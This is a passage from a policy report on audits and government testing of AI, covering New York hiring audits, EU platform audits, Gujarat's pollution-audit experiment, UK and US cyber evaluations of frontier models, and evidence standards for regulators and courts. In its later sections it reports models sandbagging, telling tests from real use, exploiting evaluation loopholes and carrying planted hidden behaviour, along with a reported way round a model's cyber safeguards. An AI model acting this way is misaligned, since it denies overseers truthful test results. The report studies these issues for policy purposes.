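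The audits could be useful in less visible ways, such as by leading a platform to fix a problem the auditor found. Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026) describe a second round of audits covering 23 services in the same year that the Commission obtained binding commitments from TikTok, but the timing does not show that one led to the other. Zornetta (2026) examines the audits as one part of a system of transparency duties, so their main use may be to help officials check what a platform says elsewhere.

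Slow enforcement does not show that the reports are bad, either. *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment*, written before the fine on X, attributes the delay to the complexity of the law and to tensions with the United States over trade and the war in Ukraine. Better audits would have helped only with the law's complexity.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, industrial plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its air and water emissions. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost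 around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and moved about half of them, chosen at random, to a new system for two years. It made four changes:

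- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers', and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

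Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at plants that had stayed on the old system. The auditors there had reported that 93% of the plants were within the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Auditors seem to have picked numbers that made a plant look legal without attracting attention.

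Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants that did not pay them. This is strong evidence that incentives mattered more than individual auditors' honesty or skill.

Six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants on the new system, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. Among plants whose waste water received no further treatment, biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic pollution in water, averaged 191 milligrams per litre, with a standard deviation of 203. The legal limit was 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which would still leave the average plant at nearly five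 times the limit. This helps to explain why the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

### Penalties for the worst polluters

How the regulator used its powers explains which plants cleaned up. Its toughest measures were warning a plant that it would be closed and ordering its electricity cut off. It used these measures in fewer than 10% of cases where inspectors found pollution between 1 and 1.5 times the limit, and in more than 70% of cases where pollution was above ten times the limit. A truthful audit was therefore a serious threat only to the dirtiest plants, which accounted for almost all the improvement.

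The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant on the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably had its own effect, but the researchers did not assign it at random. The project also paid for the central fund, and nobody knows whether auditors and engineers would have started to collude if the project had lasted ten years. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, but warn that these estimates depend on strong assumptions.

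In a second experiment in Gujarat, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues had the regulator double its inspections of some plants and choose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. Left to itself, the regulator inspected half the plants less than once a year and visited the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. The researchers calculate that visits the regulator chose itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would. Choosing auditors at random helps because it stops plants from shopping for a lenient one, but choosing which plants to inspect at random wastes visits on those that are already fairly clean. The regulator's information about pollution was poor, however, so it would have chosen better with reliable audits.

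### Truthful reports, a standard and the power to act

| | New York hiring tools | EU platforms | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Employer | Platform | Plant | Researchers, at random |
| Who pays | Employer | Platform | Plant | Central fund |
| What counts as a pass | No pass mark | Mostly the platform's own benchmarks | Legal limit | Legal limit |
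| Who can act on a bad result | Discrimination agencies and litigants, but not DCWP | European Commission | Pollution regulator | Pollution regulator |

Gujarat's old system failed because the reports were false, even though it had a clear limit and a regulator that could shut a plant down. The regulator knew they were false and gave the audits only a cursory review. The plants sued to overturn the audit requirement, arguing that the regulator never followed up. Once the reports became believable, the existing limits and penalties started to work without any change in the law.

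New York lacks more than Gujarat did, because truthful audits alone would show DCWP more ratios below 0.8 but it could do nothing about them as long as the employer had published them. Wright and colleagues suggest setting a minimum ratio, defining the law's scope by what a tool does instead of how an employer says it uses it, and collecting all reports in one place. The minimum is the riskiest of these to adopt by itself. While employers choose and pay the auditor and can leave out some periods of data, a minimum of 0.80 would probably produce many ratios of 0.81, much as Gujarat's limits produced readings just under the limit. Employers might reach the minimum by leaving out one bad quarter, without inventing any numbers.

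In the EU, the Commission has ample power, and paying auditors from a central fund would probably make them more willing to criticise. Central funding would not help when an auditor honestly confirms that a platform has met a lax benchmark. In those cases, the Commission would get more from writing some of the benchmarks itself. The same applies to any law that lets the developers of the most capable AI models decide what their safety tests have to show.

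In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no market where anyone other than the audited party hired the auditor, and New York and the EU have both kept that arrangement. Repeat checks would be harder to carry over to some audits than to others. A second auditor with the same applicant records could recalculate an impact ratio in an afternoon, so New York could check a fifth of its audits fairly cheaply if it had the power to demand the records. But two honest auditors could disagree about whether a platform has done enough to protect children, and a bonus for agreeing would mostly teach each to guess the other's answer.

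## How have governments used tests of the most capable AI models?

The pollution audits in Gujarat began to work when truthful reports reached a regulator that could already shut a plant down. Government tests of frontier AI models start from a weaker position because the people who run them have no power over the companies. AISI, the British testing institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). AISI published its first overview of its results in December 2025 and did not intend it to make policy recommendations, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. CAISI, part of the American standards agency NIST, describes itself as the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing.

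Developers give AISI early access voluntarily, and they might be less willing to if it could fine them. But because AISI can't, another body has to act on each finding, and that body may have other priorities or lack the power to address the problem.

Purchasing decisions are one of the simpler ways for governments to act on test results. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will support the evaluation of AI systems during procurement by the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies. An agency that is dissatisfied with a result can decline to buy the product without a new law or proof that the company broke an existing one.

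### Filings that the law requires

Under some recent laws, officials get test findings directly from developers. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time a model reaches the market. In it, they have to describe the model and their tests, and explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable.

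Article 90 of the Act also lets a panel of independent scientific experts send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or is powerful enough to fall under the stricter rules. The panel must set out its facts and reasons. The Commission may then demand documents, test the model itself, or require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it, but it does not have to act.

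California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a transparency report for each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The office collects this information but cannot order a company to change a model. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a company fails to publish or report what the law requires, or fails to follow its own framework.

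Outsiders have almost no information about how officials have used these filings. Developers share full model reports only with the AI Office, and SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The state's first annual summary, with companies' names removed, is not due until January 2027. Under the AI Act's original timetable, the Commission could not fine these developers until August 2026. More is known about cases in which officials publicly responded to a test, including a large one that began in April 2026.

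### Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test of the model, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. In *capture-the-flag* challenges, a model has to find a hidden piece of data by exploiting a weakness in a system. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete a year earlier. The second kind of test uses a *cyber range*, which is a simulated computer network. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a company's network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

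AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. The test range had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%.

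| Date in 2026 | Days after the announcement | Who acted | What they did | Did they cite an AISI test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 April (reported) | 5 | Bank of England, Financial Conduct Authority, Treasury | Held urgent talks with the cybersecurity agency and major banks | Not known |
| 15 April | 8 | Two ministers | Wrote an open letter to businesses | Yes |
| 21 April | 14 | Ofcom, the communications regulator | Wrote to operators of essential services | Yes, with a link |
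| 15 May | 38 | Bank, Financial Conduct Authority, Treasury | Issued a joint statement to financial firms | No |
| 9 July | 93 | Governor of the Bank | Wrote to a parliamentary committee | Yes, for a later model |
| 2 September | 148 | Financial Conduct Authority | Published a review of frontier AI and cyber resilience | No |

The earliest reactions were probably prompted more by Anthropic than by AISI. In Washington, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of the big banks on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Reuters (2026), citing a Financial Times story, also linked the British talks to Anthropic's model. AISI may have briefed the Bank privately by then, but there is no public record of it.

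### Two letters about the same test

The clearest cases of officials using the April test are a letter from ministers and a letter from Ofcom. Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, told business leaders that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. Six days later, Black (2026), in *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, told operators of essential services on Ofcom's behalf that AISI had found it "incrementally more capable". Both descriptions have some basis, because AISI reported continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges and significant improvement on simulated attacks. But a company that received both letters could reasonably have been unsure how large an improvement AISI had found. Neither letter mentioned that the simulated network had no defenders.

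The ministers also wrote that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures something narrower, the length of tasks that models can complete alone "in our narrow cyber suite", according to its index of publications. If models could complete two-hour tasks in that suite before a doubling, they can complete four-hour tasks after it. This does not mean that they are twice as likely to break into a real company. The faster pace still matters, because task lengths that double every four months grow eightfold in a year, compared with less than threefold if they double every eight months.

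Both letters asked for things the government already recommended. Kendall and Jarvis wanted boards to discuss cyber risk, get certified under an existing scheme and follow advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the state's cybersecurity agency. They used AISI's result mainly to draw attention to this advice, which is close to symbolic use, though not improper. Ofcom's letter is closer to instrumental use, because Black told operators to assess and mitigate the risks from frontier models under their existing security duties, and promised to check their progress. But the letter created no new duty, and Black cited the ministers' letter as part of the reason for writing.

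### What the financial regulators did

There are fewer signs of the test in the financial regulators' documents. Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported that a group of banks and public authorities convened by the Bank met on 22 April to discuss Mythos and concluded that the industry was "prepared". A week before the meeting, ministers had warned that the pace of change might test every institution in the country.

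In the joint statement of 15 May, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank and the Treasury went further than AISI had in its published account of Mythos, writing that current models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, at higher speed and lower cost. They gave no source, so it is unclear whether the judgement came from AISI, the NCSC, the banks or Anthropic. They added that they did not intend to introduce new expectations. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026), a law firm's note, points out that the statement followed Anthropic's agreement to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, at the request of the Bank's governor.

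By then AISI had tested a second powerful model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Today reports that AISI published the result on 30 April, with GPT-5.5 averaging 71.4% on the hardest challenges and Mythos 68.6%. AISI had earlier given Mythos 73%, so an official who compared the headline figures from the two publications would have wrongly ranked Mythos above GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5 also provides a rough check on what drove officials, because if test scores determined their response, a model with similar scores should have caused similar alarm. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics of the Mythos excitement have pointed to GPT-5.5's comparable results on a range of cyber benchmarks. The urgent talks in April were about Mythos, which Anthropic had presented as dangerous. That suggests the company's warning and the press coverage mattered more than the scores.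 However, a second model of the same strength is less surprising than the first, and officials had already started to respond when GPT-5.5 arrived.

On 25 June, Meg Hillier, chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee, wrote to the Bank of England about frontier AI and cybersecurity. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey (2026), replied two weeks later and cited AISI's GPT-5.5 test, published 70 days earlier, in a footnote. He explained that success in a simulated environment did not by itself show that models could reliably attack well-defended targets, but argued that regulators should not assume this limit would last.

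Bailey said the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its tests of the financial system, giving more weight to disruption that hits many firms at once, and considering whether firms needed better ways to rebuild their systems after an attack. These plans look like conceptual use, because the test helped to change how the Bank described the problem without dictating any one measure. But Bailey credited a range of sources, including private information from supervised firms. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) shows that the committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, had also judged that patching large numbers of newly discovered flaws could itself cause outages. No AISI test had measured that risk.

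The Bank was already under pressure to do more about AI. In January, according to Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks*, the Treasury Committee accused financial regulators of exposing the public to serious harm by doing too little about AI. The Bank rejected the charge but agreed to take further steps, and on 1 April, before the Mythos announcement, it promised the committee that it would include AI scenarios in its tests.

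The FCA based its September review on observations from firms that were using frontier models to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Firms said that AI was finding flaws faster than they could fix them, and that their results depended less on the model than on the controls, tools and expert reviewers around it. The FCA set no new rules and cited no AISI test. It had asked whether firms could keep up, which AISI's test of a model on a simulated network could not show. Tests may have contributed to the decision to hold the review, since the FCA referred back to its May statement, but the documents do not establish this.

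AISI could have more influence on the Bank and the FCA than their citations suggest. Bailey wrote that AISI took part in the May meeting of the Bank's industry group on the response to frontier AI, but nobody has published what its staff told the banks.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American government took much stronger action on 12 June, on evidence that the public has barely seen. The Commerce Department used export control powers to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only three days before. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, and that the company disabled both models for everyone to comply.

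Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, calls this the first known American use of export control authority of this kind. According to the firm, Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with certain cybersecurity tasks. Researchers at Amazon had gotten such help from the model. Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

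If the reported concern was the real reason, this was a very fast instrumental use of a finding. It did not require a published test, an error rate or a comparison with other models. A comparison would have helped to check Anthropic's argument that other capable models, including one it still offered, could find the same weakness. CAISI could have made one by giving the same tasks to several models. If they had all done equally well, withdrawing Fable 5 would have provided very little protection.

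The measure also seems to suit the government's available powers better than it suits the problem found. Anyone who knows a way around a model's safeguards can use it, whatever their citizenship, but export controls concern access by foreigners. On 26 June, after two weeks of negotiation, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations.

### Chinese models in Washington

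CAISI has tested Chinese models more systematically, but it is harder to see that these tests affected any decision, partly because governments began restricting the Chinese company DeepSeek's products before CAISI published a test of its models. Inside Global Tech (2025) described rapid moves by federal and state governments to restrict the products in February 2025. In April 2025, the House Select Committee on China called DeepSeek a weapon in the Chinese Communist Party's arsenal, as PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security* reported. CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models that September because President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to test Chinese models.

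Later evaluations mostly measured how far Chinese models trailed American ones. CAISI judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, to be the most capable Chinese model at the time but behind the leading American ones. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. On cyber tasks alone, the UK AI Security Institute found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, matched the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. For the newer Kimi K3, CAISI based its preliminary cyber score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and reported a wider margin of error than for other models.

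CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safety. It found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. But GLM-5.2 appeared harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a report on American companies' use of Chinese *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, run and adapt. According to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the report's 12 recommendations include banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro about seven months before the report, in the same month that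 the chairs opened their inquiry. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) linked the inquiry to a White House memo on *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model. The memo accused mainly Chinese groups of doing this to American models on an industrial scale.

Most of the evidence described in accounts of the report came from businesses. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), a Lawfare article, the case studies of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, drew on the companies' own submissions, documents and briefings. The usage data came from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different models. In August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of American requests there, measured by volume of text.

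Uren finds the report vague about the security risks. The chairs wrote that risks were growing as the models improved, and that ordinary security evaluations might not detect them. There is some evidence for this worry. AISI, working with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that planting hidden behaviour in a model through its training data may be easier than people had believed. But under this argument no test result could count against a ban, because a poor score would support it and a good score would only suggest that the danger was well hidden.

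Capability tests cannot settle the chairs' other main concern, dependence on China. A critic can call a model second-rate if CAISI finds it eight months behind, or say that dependence is becoming more dangerous if the gap closes. The figures could serve as background to the debate or be used to support one side, but the public accounts do not show that they changed any of the 12 recommendations.

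The inquiry had an effect before Congress passed any legislation. The company behind Cursor told the committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese models, and Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* quotes the reason as "geopolitical risk". The plan was a response to political pressure and would make sense even if every test of the models had been reassuring.

Congress barred DeepSeek from intelligence agencies' systems in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, and an order made public in October 2026 banned it from federal civilian agencies' systems. Both bans came after CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, so the evaluation could have strengthened the case for them. But politicians were calling for such bans before CAISI tested the model, and the timing alone does not establish that the evaluation made a difference.

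### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

AISI acknowledged in April that its ranges lacked defences, and it spent part of the year building harder ones. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to build, and that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI announced that two models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

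Twelve successes out of 12 are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%, so the result is much firmer than the three in ten from April. It holds for the test conditions, which helped the models in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports AISI's disclosures that OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a wrongly configured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. AISI also thinks that larger budgets or human help could have improved the results, so the test may also understate what the models can do.

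The official response came the same day from Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, who called the result a significant step up and urged organisations to reassess their risks. He cited the test directly and repeated its main limits. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he cautions against reading it as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. His response differed sharply from the April letters. One likely reason is that the NCSC had helped to review the design of the simulated network, so its staff knew what the test could show before they saw the result.

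The NCSC told organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, to take old systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them, and to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Haigh admitted that these measures were not new but said they had become more urgent. This is instrumental use in a modest sense. The agency applied the finding to its guidance at once, but it is not a regulator and companies may ignore its advice.

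It is also unclear how much the test added to what officials already believed. OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework on 3 September, 89 days earlier, and Mathrubhumi reports that the company delayed public access as a result. Engadget reports that some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had been down for days after an AI-powered hack. Either the rating or the hack would have given the NCSC a reason to repeat its advice. The test added a measurement by someone other than the developer and a clear comparison to the older model that failed.

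Four days after publication is too soon to expect a regulator to have changed a requirement. The Bank of England's response will be worth watching, because this test bears directly on the caveat about well-defended targets in Bailey's July letter. Zero Energy was much better defended than the network Mythos Preview broke into, but nobody was defending it in real time. The Bank could reasonably keep the caveat for that reason, or decide that the limit it describes has weakened so much that banks should not rely on it.

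## How strong must the evidence be before a regulator acts?

After December's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, the Bank of England could reasonably keep or drop its caveat about well-defended targets. Many regulators face a similar choice, because even a careful test leaves some doubt about whether a system is dangerous. How much doubt they should tolerate depends on the harm they fear and the drawbacks of stepping in. Courts also impose requirements.

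### One report, two decisions

Suppose that regulators in two countries receive the same laboratory report on a chatbot that advises people about medical symptoms. Before reading it, both put the chance that the chatbot is dangerous at 10%, based on similar products. The laboratory's test flags 80% of dangerous systems, but it also flags 10% of safe ones by mistake. If the laboratory tested 1,000 such chatbots, it would get these results:

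| | Test flags it | Test clears it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Share that is dangerous | 47% | 2% | 10% |

A flag raises the chance of danger from 10% to about 47% (80 out of 170), and a clear result lowers it to about 2% (20 out of 830).

A standard rule in decision theory is to act when the probability of harm, multiplied by its size, exceeds the cost of acting. Both regulators think that the chatbot the laboratory flagged would do €100 million of harm if it is dangerous, and that withdrawing it would prevent all of this. They put the probability that it is dangerous at 47%, so the expected harm is €47 million. In the first country, people can easily see a doctor instead, so withdrawal would cost only €20 million and the regulator orders it. In the second country, clinics are scarce and withdrawal would cost patients €60 million,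 so the regulator leaves the chatbot in use.

Both regulators have read the report correctly. The first should act whenever the chance of danger is above 20% (€20 million divided by €100 million), and the second only when it is above 60%. They would also disagree if they had started with different estimates of that chance. After the same flag, a regulator who started at 2% would reach 14%, and one who started at 30% would reach 77%.

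*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) describes a similar effect in policies on AI-generated media. Changing the weights on preventing harm, saving money and following the public's priorities produced largely different sets of recommended policies, although a few measures came up consistently.

A second test could change either regulator's decision. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, a second flag would raise the chance of danger to 88%, and the second regulator would withdraw the chatbot too. A clear result would lower the chance to 16%, and the first regulator should then let the chatbot return. But if the second test reused the first one's questions, it would probably repeat the same mistakes and add much less information.

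Regulators can also choose a cheaper measure. Suppose that stopping the chatbot from answering questions about drug doses would cost €5 million and prevent half the harm. The expected saving is €23.5 million, so even the second regulator should do it. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continually updating estimates of AI risk, takes a similar approach. In its example, the response to a suspect data source becomes stricter as the probability of a problem rises. The paper justifies acting before anyone knows whether the system's answer was wrong, partly on the grounds that the step is reversible.

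*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends setting the standard of evidence before testing where possible, based on how severe and reversible an error would be and what alternatives exist. Setting it in advance makes it harder for a regulator or a company to change the standard after seeing the result.

Regulators rarely know these numbers. In particular, few AI tests have a measured rate of detecting dangerous systems. The rule is still useful because it shows whether two officials disagree about the test, the harm or the cost.

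### Why tests rarely prove that a capability is absent

The 2% chance that a cleared chatbot is dangerous depends on the test catching 80% of dangerous systems. If it caught only 30%, a clear result would leave an 8% chance of danger. If it caught 10%, the same share it flags among safe systems, a clear result would provide no information.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can show the least a model can do but not the most. A model that breaks into a computer during a test has shown that it can break into that kind of computer, but if it fails, the testers may have given it poor instructions or tools. On one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. Another team then gave it better tools, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them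 when it could try repeatedly. An official who had relied on the first result would have badly underestimated the model.

A model may also perform poorly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that a capable model can reproduce whatever its evaluator expects of a weaker one. Improving the evaluator solves this problem, whereas pressing the model harder does not.

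A negative result can be informative even when the test is unrealistically easy. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, give the example of a cybersecurity test that shows the model which lines of code contain the flaw. A model that clearly fails with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but success is weak evidence that it could carry one out, because real attackers get no such hint. They suggest starting with cheap, easy tests and moving to more realistic ones if the results are unclear or worrying. This reasoning assumes the model is trying to succeed, so signs of sandbagging would undermine it.

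Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests are enough to measure bias or show that a capability is present, but that showing a model has no hidden objectives also requires evidence from inside the model. They cite a study in which detectors trained on a model's internal activity caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If only one response in 1,000 were deceptive, however, about ten of every eleven alarms would be false. Outside testers also seldom get the necessary access to a model's internals.

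A reassuring report is most useful when the testers had better tools and access than a likely attacker would. When the possible harm is very large, even a small remaining chance of it can justify precautions. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

### What a finding has to survive in court

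A company that loses money because of a regulator's decision can challenge that decision. The legal test depends on how the regulator used the finding.

| | US agency making a rule | Expert witness in a US federal court | EU or UK regulator imposing a fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the agency weigh the evidence and explain its choice? | Is the expert's method reliable enough to use at trial? | Did this company break this rule? |
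| Strength of evidence | A reasoned explanation that fits the record | More likely than not that the method is reliable | UK: more likely than not. EU: precise and consistent proof |
| Who checks | A reviewing court | The trial judge | A tribunal or court, on appeal |

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to strike down agency decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious". Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, explains that under the Supreme Court's *State Farm* decision, an agency fails this test if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. In the blog's example, officials who want to tighten the limit on ozone pollution would have to review the health evidence, consider alternatives that include keeping the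 current limit, and explain their choice.

An agency can sometimes act without proof that harm is more likely than not. It could base a rule for medical chatbots on a 47% chance of danger if the law allowed it to act on such a risk and it explained why the benefits were worth the cost. The rule would be open to legal challenge if the agency relied on a test of different software, as Essex Police did when it chose a match threshold. An agency that licensed AI models would also have to justify its test criteria, apply them consistently and have a reasonable basis for failing a model, according to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025).

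A rule that the law does not authorise is invalid, however strong the evidence for it. In 2024 the US Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Bolinder (2026) argues that courts should now be stricter about whether an agency has the power to act and more lenient about how it uses that power. If courts follow this advice, an agency with clear authority over AI could act on fairly uncertain test results, while an agency that relied on a broad reading of an older law could lose in court even if its test results were excellent.

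Expert witnesses face a different test, known as the *Daubert* standard after a 1993 Supreme Court case. The judge considers the method's error rate and whether others can test it, experts have reviewed it, standards control its use, and specialists generally accept it. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) applies these factors to watermarks, hidden signals that mark content as AI-generated. It identifies the error rate as the critical weakness, because evidence with an unstable or unknown rate is hard to admit.

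Courts sometimes require less than this. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) examines cases involving TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA samples. Courts overwhelmingly refused to make its developer disclose the code to defendants, whichever standard of evidence applied. Nebraska's Supreme Court accepted the program as reliable without requiring independent testing of the code. Evidence from a weak tool can therefore be admitted, and the other side may not have the information to show its flaws. But in a murder case described in *A relationship and not a thing* (2022), prosecutors withdrew evidence from ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunshots by sound, after questions about whether specialists generally accepted the system.

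To fine a company, a regulator must show that the company broke a specific rule. In the UK, the data protection regulator must prove this on the balance of probabilities, and a tribunal can re-examine the facts. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. It must first share its preliminary findings with the company and let it reply. In competition cases, the closest precedent, EU courts put the burden of proof on the Commission and give companies the benefit of the doubt.

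By these standards, one flag that leaves a 47% chance that a chatbot is dangerous would not prove the danger, but a second independent flag might. Judges seldom calculate such probabilities, and they would also consider other evidence. Regulators can often avoid the problem by penalising something easier to prove, such as a failure to run a required test. For example, the Commission could fine X without measuring any harm to users.

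Vague duties make violations harder to prove. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but gives little guidance on what this involves, according to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026). A company could argue that its own method qualifies. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), there is also no official method for estimating from an audit report how likely it is that an AI error could be proved in court. A revised EU directive shifts the burden of proof in lawsuits over defective products when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but it doesn't help a regulator that wants to impose a fine.

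### Which AI tests would hold up?

| Type of test | What it can support | Likely line of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or bias test on known cases | Error rates for one version at one setting | Real conditions differ from the test |
| Benchmark | A score under stated settings | Missing settings, or no proven link between score and harm |
| Red-teaming that makes a system misbehave | The system can do this | It happens rarely, or only with expert effort |
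| Search that finds no dangerous capability | These testers did not find one | Too little time, weak tools or sandbagging |

Accuracy and bias tests probably have the best chance in court. The National Physical Laboratory's tests of facial recognition had a published method and known error rates at several match thresholds, which cover much of what a judge would ask about. A successful red-teaming attack can also be strong evidence if the testers kept a record that others can replay. Such an attack shows that the system can misbehave, but a regulator would need an error rate to show that it does so often. NTIA recommends that audits of broader qualities, such as trustworthiness, ideally use replicable, standardised and transparent methods, which would help a finding in any of these legal settings.

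Benchmark results are weaker evidence, because most omit at least one setting needed to rerun the test, and getting from a score to a finding that people will get hurt takes several further inferences.

Clean test results are only weak evidence that a model is safe, so their effect depends on who carries the burden of proof. If a regulator must show that a model is dangerous, the developer can point to clean results and demand better evidence, but those results may not be enough if the developer must show that the model is safe before release. The legislature's decision about who carries the burden may therefore affect the outcome more than any improvement in testing would.

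### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

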